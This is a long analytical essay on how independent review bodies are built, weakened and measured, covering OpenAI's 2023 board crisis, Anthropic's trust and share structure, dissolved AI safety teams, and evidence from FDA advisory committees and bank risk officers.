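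This balance did not protect OTA's funding. Republicans won both chambers in November 1994 after promising to shrink the government, and they decided to start with Congress. Their leaders argued that OTA's reports often took more than a year and duplicated the work of other bodies, such as the Congressional Research Service. The House voted in the summer of 1995 to keep a smaller version of the office, but the final budget included only enough money to close it, and it shut that September.

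Critics, including some Republicans, thought this was a false economy. OTA cost about $22 million a year, roughly 1% of what Congress spent on itself. Its supporters credited one report, on the Social Security Administration's computers, with saving $368 million, enough to fund the office for nearly 17 years. Critics also suspected that the new leaders preferred experts they could pick themselves. OTA had irritated Republicans in the 1980s by doubting that President Reagan's missile defence programme would work. However, the same Congress cut House committee staff by about a third, so OTA was not the only target.

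Congress never repealed the 1972 law that created the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), so the office still exists in law but has no staff or money. Designers of a review body should probably give its annual budget at least as much attention as its charter. The prepaid trust that funds Meta's Oversight Board protects it better than an annual budget would.

### The vaccine committee

The Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices advises the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention on which vaccines Americans should get and when. Once the agency adopts a recommendation, federal law generally requires health insurers to cover the vaccine, so the committee's votes have more practical force than most advice. Members serve four-year terms that end at different times, which normally prevents a new administration from replacing them all at once.

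On 9 June 2025 the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., a longtime critic of vaccines, dismissed all 17 members of the federal vaccine advisory committee. He said that "persistent conflicts of interest" had plagued the committee and that it had become a rubber stamp for new vaccines. He also complained that the Biden administration had appointed 13 of the 17 in 2024, which would have prevented Trump's appointees from having a majority until 2028.

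The complaint about timing has some merit, because an outgoing government can use long terms to bind its successor. The complaint about conflicts of interest is weaker. Researchers at the University of Southern California reported in the medical journal *JAMA* that 43% of members had declared a conflict in 2000 but only 5% in 2024. The dismissed members wrote in the same journal that their removal had critically weakened the vaccine programme. Bill Cassidy, a Republican senator and doctor, had voted to confirm Kennedy after getting assurances about the committee. He now feared that Kennedy would fill it with people who knew nothing about vaccines "except suspicion".

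Two days later Kennedy named eight replacements, several of whom had criticised Covid vaccines. In December the new committee voted to stop recommending the hepatitis B vaccine for every newborn.

The American Academy of Pediatrics and other medical groups sued. In March 2026 Brian Murphy, a federal judge in Boston, put on hold the appointments of 13 of the new members and the votes the committee had taken. He found that the government had probably broken the law requiring advisory committees to be balanced. By his count, at most six of the 15 members had meaningful experience of vaccines. The ruling was preliminary, and the health department said it expected a higher court to overturn it.

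Murphy did not give the 17 dismissed members their seats back. A court may therefore limit whom a leader appoints without limiting the leader's power to dismiss. The ruling came nine months after the dismissals, and the committee could not work with most of its members suspended. A leader who mainly wants to stop hearing from a committee might accept that outcome.

### OpenAI's board in November 2023

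Unlike any of these experts, OpenAI's directors could dismiss the leader. TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes* explains that they answered to a nonprofit and had no duty to increase profits for shareholders. They also chose their own successors. Three directors left in 2023 and the remaining six could not agree on replacements, so four votes were enough to remove Sam Altman.

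Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, held two of the six seats. The other directors were the chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and three people from outside the company: Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner. That autumn Sutskever assembled about seventy pages of Slack messages to show why Altman and Brockman should not run OpenAI. He was so worried about Altman finding out that he sent them to the outside directors as disappearing messages, according to a New Yorker article that thezvi summarises in *OpenAI #16*.

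On Friday 17 November the four other directors dismissed Altman and removed Brockman as chair. In a statement, they accused Altman of not being "consistently candid" with them but gave no examples. They appointed Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, as interim chief executive. Brockman resigned that evening.

The directors had prepared badly for the reaction. Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI, heard of the decision only minutes before the public did. Altman set up what he called a "sort of government-in-exile" at home and spent more than 12 hours a day on calls, according to his phone records. On the Sunday night the directors replaced Murati, who wanted Altman back, with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video-streaming site Twitch. Microsoft then offered jobs to Altman, Brockman and any OpenAI employee who wanted to follow them.

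More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to take jobs at Microsoft unless the directors reinstated Altman and resigned. Sutskever signed it too, and said he regretted his part in the dismissal. The staff had several reasons to sign. Many admired Altman, and nobody had told them what he was supposed to have done. They also owned valuable shares, and would soon be able to sell some at a price that valued OpenAI at around $86 billion.

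By the night of 21 November the directors had agreed to take Altman back. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever lost their seats, and D'Angelo stayed on the board. Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce, became chair. Altman accepted an investigation and did not regain his board seat until the following March.

The directors' legal power got them some concessions from Altman. Their main problem was that they could remove him but could not make anyone work for his successor. Over 90% of the staff were ready to leave for Microsoft, so the directors might soon have controlled a company with hardly any employees. They would have been in a stronger position if they had recruited a willing successor, warned Microsoft, and explained their reasons to staff on the first day. Any of these steps would also have made Altman more likely to hear about the plan in time to stop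 it.

### Whether safety was the reason

The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. In March 2024 the firm concluded that the directors had acted within their authority but that Altman's conduct did not require his removal. Stokel-Walker notes that the firm attributed the decision to a breakdown in trust and not to concerns about AI safety. The firm also found that the directors had acted in a hurry, without a full inquiry and without giving Altman a chance to respond.

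OpenAI published only a summary, and both Altman's allies and his critics have relied on it since. Toner told the Swiss broadcaster SRF that the directors had decided they could no longer trust Altman because they weren't getting the information they needed to make sure the company did the right thing (SRF's *Ex-Verwaltungsrätin von OpenAI Helen Toner über Folgen von KI*). On her account, the directors doubted that they would find out about a dangerous model, rather than reacting to a particular one.

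Toner had gone further on a podcast in May 2024. She said Altman had repeatedly given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes, and had tried to push her off the board after she published a paper he disliked. Taylor replied that he was disappointed she kept raising the matter, and pointed to WilmerHale's conclusion. Toner was on the losing side of the dispute, so she has reason to defend what she did. But Murati's later testimony about the GPT-4 Turbo review supports at least part of Toner's complaint.

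Toner and McCauley wrote in The Economist that month that companies cannot reliably oversee themselves under the pressure of profit incentives. Toner now wants AI companies to let independent auditors check whether the companies do what they claim.

### Anthropic's trust and its founders

Anthropic's customers and investors spent that weekend asking whether the same thing could happen there. Its general counsel, Brian Israel, assured them that it couldn't. One reason, a spokesperson said in TheWrap's *After OpenAI's Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity*, was that the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) "could not remove the CEO or President" or any other employee. At the time, the trust chose only one of five directors. It now has a say over four of seven but still has no direct power over the chief executive.

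Anthropic raised a record $81.3 billion when it went public in November 2026. Its prospectus divides the stock into five classes, according to NDTV Profit.

| Class | Holder | Votes |
|---|---|---|
| T | LTBT | Elects and removes the "Class T" directors, who are a majority of the board |
| F | A company belonging to the seven founders | 50.1% on general matters, including the election of the other directors |
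| E | Employees other than the founders | Limited matters only |
| N | Mainly strategic business partners | Generally none |
| A | Public investors and others | One vote per share, 49.9% in total on general matters |

Class T, F and E shares carry no right to dividends or other financial returns, so the trust's share gives it no financial stake in Anthropic's profits. This should make it easier for trustees to support an expensive delay. Anthropic also cannot dilute the votes of the trust or the founders by issuing more stock, according to UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights*.

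The founders decide by majority how to cast the votes of their single Class F share, so four people can control 50.1% of the vote (The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*). Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* adds that each "continuing" founder has one vote, so if only three remained, two would be enough. The founders also own about 1.7 billion Class A shares between them, counting certain stock options, which raises their share of the vote above 50.1%, and nobody else will be able to outvote them (Wise, 2026, *Anthropic IPO Live*).

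Anthropic's trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors, as loops (2026) explains in *Anthropic's corporate structure*. The founders do not elect them, at least formally. The trust is supposed to have five trustees, with experience in areas such as AI safety and national security. Paul Christiano, who now helps oversee OpenAI, was one of the first trustees.

This protects trustees from the company, because Amodei can't dismiss them. But nobody outside the trust can replace a complacent trustee. Trustees serve one-year terms, so if a simple majority is enough, three of them could drop a dissenting colleague within a year. Stokel-Walker also reports that the founders helped choose the original trustees, and a group that elects its own members may keep electing people like those already on it. Kevin Frazier, the Texas law scholar, told him that the arrangement was "a gamble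 of sorts on the character of those individuals".

The trust's founding agreement is not public, so outsiders can't check the rules for removing a trustee or filling a vacancy.

### What it would take to replace Dario Amodei

If the trustees became convinced that Amodei was about to release a dangerous model and would not listen to objections, they couldn't order him to stop. They would have to persuade the board to dismiss him, which would take four of seven votes if every director took part.

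The trust elects three directors on its own, according to *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, an Associated Press report republished by La Nación. The trust also nominates a fourth, but can neither appoint nor remove that person without the consent of the board's nominating committee, which the founders will probably control. The other shareholders elect the remaining three directors, and the founders have most of those votes. Most accounts of the prospectus leave out the consent requirement and say only that the trust appoints four directors.

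If the three directors whom only the trust elects refused to act, the trustees could replace them with people who would, giving the trustees three votes against Amodei. The three directors elected by shareholders would probably support him, and two of them may well be Amodei and his sister Daniela, Anthropic's president, who both sat on the board before the flotation. The decision would then depend on the remaining director, whom the trustees could not remove by themselves.

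The founders would not need that director's support to keep Amodei. If the seat were empty and their committee rejected every candidate, the board would have six members and could split three to three on a vote to dismiss him. He would then stay unless some other rule broke the tie.

This situation is plausible. In early October 2026, before the flotation, one of the trust's four seats was vacant. Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix, and the two members of the board's safety committee held the other three. According to loops, the company charter then in force gave the chief executive the deciding vote in a tie. Anthropic planned to change its charter again before going public, and it is unclear whether that rule survived.

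Anthropic's founders may control the nominating committee partly because of the trust's power to elect most of the board, which was meant to limit them. Nasdaq normally requires independent directors to choose or recommend board nominees, but it exempts a "controlled company", in which one party can elect most of the directors. UA.News reports that Anthropic qualifies for this exemption because of the trust's power.

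There are decent arguments for the fourth director's special status. Without it, five trustees with no money at stake could take over a company worth more than $1 trillion, and investors might reasonably ask who oversees them. Gillian Hadfield, a law professor who talked to Anthropic while it was designing the trust, told TheWrap that "stability is a key", because the founders didn't want their company to fall apart. Requiring the trustees to win over at least one director acceptable to both sides should prevent a rushed dismissal like OpenAI's.

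But it also slows a justified dismissal. The trustees would have to find new directors, who would need time to study the evidence and agree on a successor. A release as quick as Astra's could be over before the new directors met. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, told the Associated Press that trustees who disagree with the directors "may not be able to remove a majority".

### Dissolving the trust

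The founders could also respond by getting rid of the trust. This requires all seven founders' approval and a majority vote of shareholders with voting rights, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026).

Requiring the founders to be unanimous protects the trust, because a single founder who agreed with the trustees could save it. The shareholder vote may add much less. If the founders' special share counts in that vote, they have a majority before anyone else votes, so the vote adds no further protection. If the share doesn't count, the outcome would depend on investors and perhaps on employees.

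Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School worries that founders and employees could combine against the trust in a fight over whether to hold back a model for a couple of months. He told NPR that they could "neutralize [the trust's] control rights".

Anthropic's founders and employees would have a lot of money at stake. NPR estimates that each founder holds more than $20 billion and that the company's 5,300 employees together hold $232 billion, or about $44 million each on average. If a delay reduced the share price by 10%, the average employee would lose over $4 million on paper. OpenAI's staff had much less to lose than this when they sided with their chief executive in 2023.

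Anthropic's employees might behave differently. Many joined because they worry about AI, and they would know that the trust exists to deal with this kind of dispute. The founders have promised to give away 80% of their wealth, which should make the share price matter less to them. Amodei said on the day Anthropic went public that the company would take "as long as is necessary" to be confident its systems were safe. But a promise like that is most useful when the founders themselves want to delay, which is when the trust would not need to intervene.

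The possibility of dissolution could influence the trustees long before anyone proposed it. If they thought the founders would unite against them, they might accept a weaker safeguard to preserve the trust, which would look like agreement to outsiders.

### OpenAI's dissolved and reorganised teams

Dissolving Anthropic's trust would require a vote, but a chief executive can usually break up a safety team with an internal announcement, and OpenAI has done this several times.

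| Team | Its job | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Superalignment | Research on controlling AI systems much more capable than people | OpenAI dissolved it in May 2024 |
| AGI Readiness | Advice on whether OpenAI and the world were ready for human-level AI | OpenAI disbanded it in October 2024 |
| Mission Alignment | Explaining the company's mission to staff and the public | OpenAI disbanded it by February 2026 |
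| Preparedness | Assessing catastrophic risks from models | The Financial Times reported that OpenAI disbanded it in July 2026, which OpenAI denies |

None of these was a review body with power over releases. But safety committees depend on people like these for their evidence.

OpenAI's pledge to its superalignment team is a clear case of a funding promise that nobody could enforce. In July 2023, when Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike began leading the team, OpenAI pledged it 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then, over four years. Even if OpenAI had kept this promise in full, the team's share would have shrunk as the company bought more chips. If total computing power doubled every year, for example, the same amount would be 10% of the total after one year and 2.5% after three.

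The team doesn't seem to have received even that. Fortune reported in 2024 that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for computing power and had never come close to supplying the promised 20%. Leike resigned that May, around the same time as Sutskever, and wrote that his team had sometimes struggled to get the computing power it needed. He also said that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Altman acknowledged the criticism and said OpenAI had "a lot more to do". The company moved the remaining researchers to other teams.

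OpenAI could reasonably argue that researchers who work alongside product teams have more effect than a separate group that others can ignore. Leike quickly found another job and leads alignment research at Anthropic, according to Observer's *11 Executives Driving Anthropic’s Meteoric Rise in the A.I. Boom* (2025). OpenAI lost two of the few people senior enough to argue with Altman about computing power, one of whom had also been a director.

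The dispute over OpenAI's preparedness team is partly about wording, since both sides seem to agree that different people now handle different risks but disagree about whether those people still make up one team. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had given responsibility for biological and cyber risks to senior staff in existing teams, and that the company described this as streamlining before it went public. Nobody appears to have lost a job. A spokesperson told Constantin that the leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. The newspaper did not withdraw its story.

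This could work well enough. Biologists and hackers can test a model separately, and specialists inside existing teams may hear about new products sooner. Constantin is concerned that no single team now sees the results from every area. A model that is slightly worrying in three areas might pass three separate assessments, although Jain could notice the pattern if all three leaders report to her in enough detail.

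A lot therefore depends on Jain, who has no protected term. The three safety researchers OpenAI dismissed did not have one either. OpenAI has postponed its stock market listing, but it will presumably try again, and its managers could then reorganise the safety staff without asking the board's safety committee.

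## Measured effects of independent review

Cases in which a company dissolves its safety team or a leader ignores a committee make the news, so they are a poor guide to how often reviewers change decisions. Nobody appears to have measured how often this happens at AI developers. The closest quantitative studies cover drug regulation, banks and American government agencies. None of them quite measures influence, because the researchers could see what leaders did after a review but not what they would have done without one.

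### Advice on new drugs

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether a company may sell a drug. It can first ask a committee of outside experts to vote on the drug, usually at a public meeting, but doesn't have to follow the vote.

*Association Between Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committee Recommendations and Agency Actions* (Zhang, Schwartz and Ross, 2019) compared the votes at 376 meetings between 2008 and 2015 with the FDA's final decisions. Of these meetings, 271 were about whether to approve a new product, according to *When FDA and Advisory Committees Disagree* (Brennan, 2019). The FDA went against the committee 22% of the time, and in three-quarters of those cases it was stricter than the committee. It disagreed more often when the committee was divided. Press coverage and committee members' conflicts of interest made no measurable difference.

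Daval, Teng and colleagues (2023), in *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making*, studied 409 advisory committee meetings on prescription drugs from 2010 to 2021. Of the 298 votes they could compare with a later FDA action, the agency had followed 88% by November 2022. For new drugs, though, the rate of agreement depends a good deal on which way the committee voted and how long after the vote it is measured.

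| Committee's vote on a new drug | FDA's action matched the vote after one year | FDA's action matched the vote by November 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| For approval | 127 of 149 (85%) | 142 of 147 (97%) |
| Against approval | 58 of 66 (88%) | 40 of 60 (67%) |

After a year, the FDA had gone against 30 of these votes. In 22 of those cases (73%), it had held back a drug that the committee supported, which is close to the share that Zhang and colleagues found, also after a year of follow-up. By November 2022, the FDA had approved most of the drugs it had held back, and 25 disagreements remained. In 20 of them, the FDA had approved a drug that the committee had voted against.

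A vote against a drug by the FDA's advisers often led to a long delay instead of a permanent refusal. Among drugs eventually approved, the median wait was 74 days after a favourable vote and 700 days after an unfavourable one. New evidence may have emerged during the wait, so a late approval doesn't necessarily mean that the FDA overruled its advisers. The cancer drug selinexor is a clearer case, because the advisers voted to wait for trial results and the FDA approved the drug before the results arrived. Of the 26 drugs that the FDA approved after a committee first voted no, it took only six back for another vote.

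All these figures show how often the FDA agreed with its advisers, not how often the advisers changed its mind. After a year, votes and decisions matched 86% of the time. They would have matched about 55% of the time even if they had been unrelated, because both usually favoured approval. But the committee and the FDA's staff look at much the same trial results, so they would often agree even if the staff ignored the vote. A better study would need evidence of which way the FDA was leaning before the meeting.

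Daval and colleagues also raise the possibility that the FDA organises committees to favour the decision it wants. It could do so by adding temporary members for a particular meeting. *Temporary FDA Advisory Committee Members, Recommendations, and Agency Actions, 2017-2021* reports that half of the voters at 88 meetings were temporary. The majority of temporary members agreed with the FDA's later action in 77 cases, and the majority of permanent members did in 71, a difference that could be due to chance.

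The FDA has more obvious control over whether it asks its advisory committees at all. The number of committee meetings fell from 50 in 2012 to 18 in 2021. RAPS's *FDA's use of adcomms prior to drug approval* reports that committees had reviewed 59% of the new drugs approved in 2011 but only 6% of those approved in 2021. The pandemic may explain some of this, and meetings take a lot of staff time. *Factors influencing FDA drug approval decisions beyond clinical trial evidence*, a review of earlier research, suggests that the FDA is strategic about when it seeks outside advice. The rate of agreement stayed high while the committees took part in far fewer decisions, so that rate alone would not have shown most of their decline.

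### Risk officers in the financial crisis

Banks are a useful comparison because their reviewers work inside the company, as OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group does. Many banks have a chief risk officer, an executive responsible for tracking how much the bank could lose. *Risk management, corporate governance, and bank performance in the financial crisis* (Aebi, Sabato and Schmid, 2012) examines whether it matters who this officer reports to.

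One study used 2006 data on 372 American banks and measured how their shares did between July 2007 and December 2008, when the average bank lost 38%. Information on reporting lines was available for 85 of the banks, most of them fairly large. After adjusting for differences such as size and capital, banks whose risk officer reported to the board did about 24 percentage points better, and banks whose risk officer reported to the chief executive did about 28 points worse, than banks with neither arrangement. The gap between the first two groups was therefore roughly 52 points.

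The gap looks far too large to take at face value. Only seven of the 85 banks had a risk officer who reported to the board, and six had one who reported to the chief executive. If one bank in the second group did 60 points worse than the other five for some unrelated reason, the group's average would fall by ten points. Aebi and colleagues also acknowledge that the banks may have differed in ways the study couldn't measure.

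Some of the study's other results are less favorable to formal arrangements. A risk officer's seat on the executive board made no measurable difference to the share price. Banks with a separate risk committee did about 31 points worse than similar banks without one, but each meeting the committee held in 2006 was associated with an improvement of about 5 points. Taken literally, these estimates mean that a committee had to meet seven times a year before its bank did better than a bank without one, and the average committee met about four times.

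Ellul and Yerramilli (2012), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, whose final version appeared in 2013, used a broader measure. They built an index of the strength of risk management at 72 large bank holding companies, which together held 78% of the American banking system's assets. The index combines six facts about each bank:

- whether it had a chief risk officer
- whether that officer held executive rank
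- whether the officer was among the five best-paid executives
- how the officer's pay compared with the chief executive's
- whether the independent directors on the board's risk committee included someone with financial experience
- whether that committee met more often than average

They then compared each bank's index with its "tail risk" in the following year, using data from 1995 to 2010. Tail risk is the average fall in a bank's share price on its worst 5% of trading days, which was 4.7% for a typical bank. A bank whose index was one standard deviation higher (a fairly large but ordinary difference) had a tail risk 5% to 13% lower, depending on the method. For a typical bank, that would reduce the average fall on those days from 4.7% to between 4.1% and 4.4%.

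This effect is much smaller than the one Aebi and colleagues found, and easier to believe. Banks with stronger risk management also had better share returns in 2007 and 2008, but not in ordinary years. A chief executive who reduced the risk officer's authority in 2003 would probably have seen no harm to the share price for four years, and might have concluded that the officer was of little use.

### Whether cautious banks choose strong risk officers

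Cautious banks may both take fewer risks and be more likely to appoint a powerful risk officer, which could explain these results even if the officer has no effect. In that case, appointing one would not make a reckless bank more cautious.

Ellul and Yerramilli found some support for this explanation. Banks that suffered badly in the Russian financial crisis of 1998 had weaker risk management than other banks over the next decade. They also didn't strengthen it any faster, which suggests that they hadn't learned from their losses and that attitudes to risk were fairly fixed.

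Ellul and Yerramilli compared each bank with itself over time, which removes the effect of any constant attitude to risk. The link to tail risk remained, and this method produced the 13% figure. It can't rule out that a bank became more cautious and then both promoted its risk officer and sold its riskiest assets.

Ellul and Yerramilli therefore used changes at other banks to predict how strong a bank's risk management would be. Many banks strengthened their risk management between 1998 and 2000, and a bank was more likely to do so if others of a similar size had. The other banks' changes probably had no direct effect on that bank's losses several years later. Banks with stronger predicted risk management had lower losses. This test isn't conclusive either, because banks of similar size also face similar laws and markets, and Congress had loosened the rules on what banks could do in 1999.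 Ellul and Yerramilli think both explanations are partly true and hard to separate.

A law that requires banks to appoint reviewers allows a cleaner test of their effect, because when the choice is voluntary, cautious banks are more likely to appoint them. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 required publicly traded banks with at least $10 billion in assets to have a risk committee, and those with at least $50 billion to have a chief risk officer as well. *Causal Impact of Risk Oversight Functions on Bank Risk* (Balasubramanyan, Daniel and colleagues, 2019) followed 94 banks from 2005 to 2015 and compared those that the law forced to change with those that already complied and with those just too small for the law to cover.

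Neither comparison showed that the committees or risk officers had reduced risk, and one gave weak evidence that appointing a risk officer had increased it. Risk fell after the law passed, but the committees and officers do not seem to have been the reason. Banks also wrote about risk more often. The average annual report used the word "risk" 170 times in 2005 and 322 times in 2015.

This study provides little evidence about banks far above or below the two thresholds, and other parts of the law may have hidden a small effect. Its data also end in 2015, before the new officers had faced a serious crisis.

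The studies can be reconciled because they measured different things. Balasubramanyan and colleagues tested whether a bank had a risk committee or a risk officer, while the earlier index also included rank, pay and how often the committee met. A bank can satisfy a law by giving someone a title, but it is harder to fake having a risk officer among its five best-paid people. Some of the difference between banks may still arise because cautious banks choose to pay for such an officer. The White House Accord asks AI companies to have a board committee, and the experience of banks suggests that this alone may change little.

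Pernell, Jung and Dobbin, whose work Balasubramanyan and colleagues also describe, found that banks used more derivatives, which can be very risky, after hiring a chief risk officer. They attribute this to "moral licensing", in which people who have done something responsible feel freer to take risks elsewhere. An AI developer with a distinguished safety committee could easily make the same mistake.

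### How long government agencies last

A review body also has to survive long enough to have influence. The political scientist Herbert Kaufman reported in the 1970s that only 15% of the federal agencies that existed in 1923 had disappeared by 1973, which encouraged the idea that agencies are practically immortal. His figure left out agencies created after 1923 and abolished before 1973.

Lewis (2002), in *The Politics of Agency Termination*, found that 62% of American agencies created between 1946 and 1997 no longer existed by the end of that period. (*Bureaucratic Deaths*, the Wilson Quarterly's summary of his article, gives 251 out of 426, or 59%.) He also found that political turnover was one of the main causes of a higher risk of termination in a given year. An agency was more likely to disappear when its opponents came to power, as happened to the Office of Technology Assessment in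 1995.

In a later article, *Adverse Consequences of the Politics of Agency Design for Presidential Management* (2004), Lewis examined agencies that Congress had insulated from the president, for instance by placing them outside the cabinet departments or giving their heads fixed terms. He argued that these agencies last longer than others. As his title suggests, he saw this as a problem for presidents, because the agencies they control least are also the hardest to remove. Someone designing a review body, however, would want it to last.

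The selection problem from the bank studies applies here too. Congress may insulate the agencies it cares about most, which it would probably defend even without the insulation. Survival is also a poor measure of influence, since a new president has little reason to close an agency that never annoys anyone. It can also be hard to define. The US AI Safety Institute, for example, still exists as CAISI but has lost much of its original purpose.

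### Why refusal rates understate influence

A review body can affect more proposals than it refuses, because managers may withdraw those they expect it to refuse. People often judge whether a body matters by counting its refusals, which leaves out these withdrawals. Suppose a company's managers prepare 100 proposals in a year and withdraw 20 because they expect the body to refuse them. The body then refuses 2 of the remaining 80. An outsider would calculate a refusal rate of 2.5%, but the body changed 22 outcomes if managers would otherwise have gone ahead with all 22 proposals.

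A second company might have a weaker body whose managers expect few objections and withdraw nothing. If that body refuses 5 of 100 proposals, its refusal rate is twice the first body's, although it changed less than a quarter as many outcomes. Ranking the two bodies by refusals would wrongly place the weaker one first.

The hidden influence is easy to exaggerate, however, because managers drop plans for many reasons and a company has an interest in crediting its safety committee. If 12 of the 20 withdrawn proposals were also too expensive to pursue, the first body changed only 10 outcomes. The number also doesn't measure whether the changes were good, since some of the withdrawn proposals may have been safe.

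### What carries over to AI developers

FDA officials earn nothing from selling a drug, so they can accept unwelcome advice more easily than a chief executive whose company loses money with every week of delay. The FDA respected 88% of unfavourable votes for at least a year, and OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group should therefore probably expect a lower rate from Sam Altman. A six-week delay might also be strong evidence of influence at an AI developer but almost none at the FDA, because a drug can still be valuable after 700 days, while an AI model would be badly out of date.

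There are also very few developers to study. Six companies signed the White House Accord. Suppose three of them had a strong review body, and each of those three had fewer serious incidents than any of the other three. Even this result, the clearest possible, would happen by chance one time in 20. A single company's decisions also provide little evidence at first. If a committee delayed 2 of the first 10 releases it reviewed, its long-run rate of delay could plausibly be anything from about 3% to 56%.

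Choosing an outcome to measure is hard. Researchers studying banks could use share prices because a bank's bad risks eventually cost its shareholders a lot of money, but much of the harm from an AI model might fall on other people. Incident counts are a better measure in principle, but while reporting is voluntary, a company with strong reviewers may find and disclose more incidents than a careless one and so look more dangerous.

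Secrecy may be the easiest of these obstacles to remove. The FDA's committees usually meet in public and the agency publishes their votes, whereas the record of OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee is confidential. The FDA must also publish the scientific reviews behind a new drug, with any available assessments by its leaders, 30 days after approval. *Disagreements Within the US Food and Drug Administration* (MacGregor, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) used these reviews to study how often agency staff disagreed about new drugs between 2011 and 2015. Nobody outside OpenAI or Anthropic could do a similar study of staff disagreements about those companies' models.

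The banking result that seems most likely to apply to AI developers is the difference between a reviewer's title and real standing. Any company can meet a requirement only on paper, and competition gives AI developers more reason than most to do so.

### Records that would allow a similar measurement

An AI developer could make its review body's influence measurable by keeping fairly simple records.

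| Record | What it would help to show |
|---|---|
| The managers' plan, written down before the review | What the company would have done without the body |
| Each referral and its date, and each decision that managers treated as exempt | Whether managers avoid the body or consult it too late |
| Proposals that managers withdrew before review, with their reasons | How much the body deters |
| The body's recommendation, including any dissent | Whether it disagreed with the managers |
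| Conditions imposed, and whether the company met them | Influence that falls short of a refusal |
| The length and cause of each delay | Whether the body caused it or the model simply wasn't ready |
| Each overruling, with the name of the person responsible and the reason | Whether leaders follow unwelcome advice |
| Later incidents involving the model | Whether the body or the managers judged the risk better |

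The managers' original plan is probably the most valuable of these, but no public account of an AI release seems to include one. If managers had planned to release a model to everyone on 1 March, and the company released it to a small group on 22 March after the committee objected, a researcher who had the plan could see roughly what the committee had achieved.

Managers could game the record, for example by proposing an unrealistically early date so that the committee would appear to have won a delay that was coming anyway. Taking the date from the engineers' working schedule would make this harder. Lawyers may object more strongly, because a written list of overruled warnings would be very useful to someone suing the company. Managers might then stop writing things down, leaving the committee worse informed than before.

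A company could reduce this risk by publishing only yearly totals and having an outside assessor, such as METR, check them against the full records. It could also wait a year before publishing, so that competitors learned little about its plans. If six developers each recorded 20 decisions a year, they would have 360 after three years, nearly as many as Zhang and colleagues had for the FDA. That would be enough to learn how often leaders follow unfavourable advice, but not which company's structure works best.

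For minor updates, a developer could go further by sending a randomly chosen half for a full review, giving the rest its usual checks, and comparing how far each group departed from the managers' original plans. Because the updates would be assigned at random, the company's general caution couldn't explain the difference. The experiment would reveal less about a release like Astra, where the pressure to go ahead is much greater and no responsible company would leave the review to chance.
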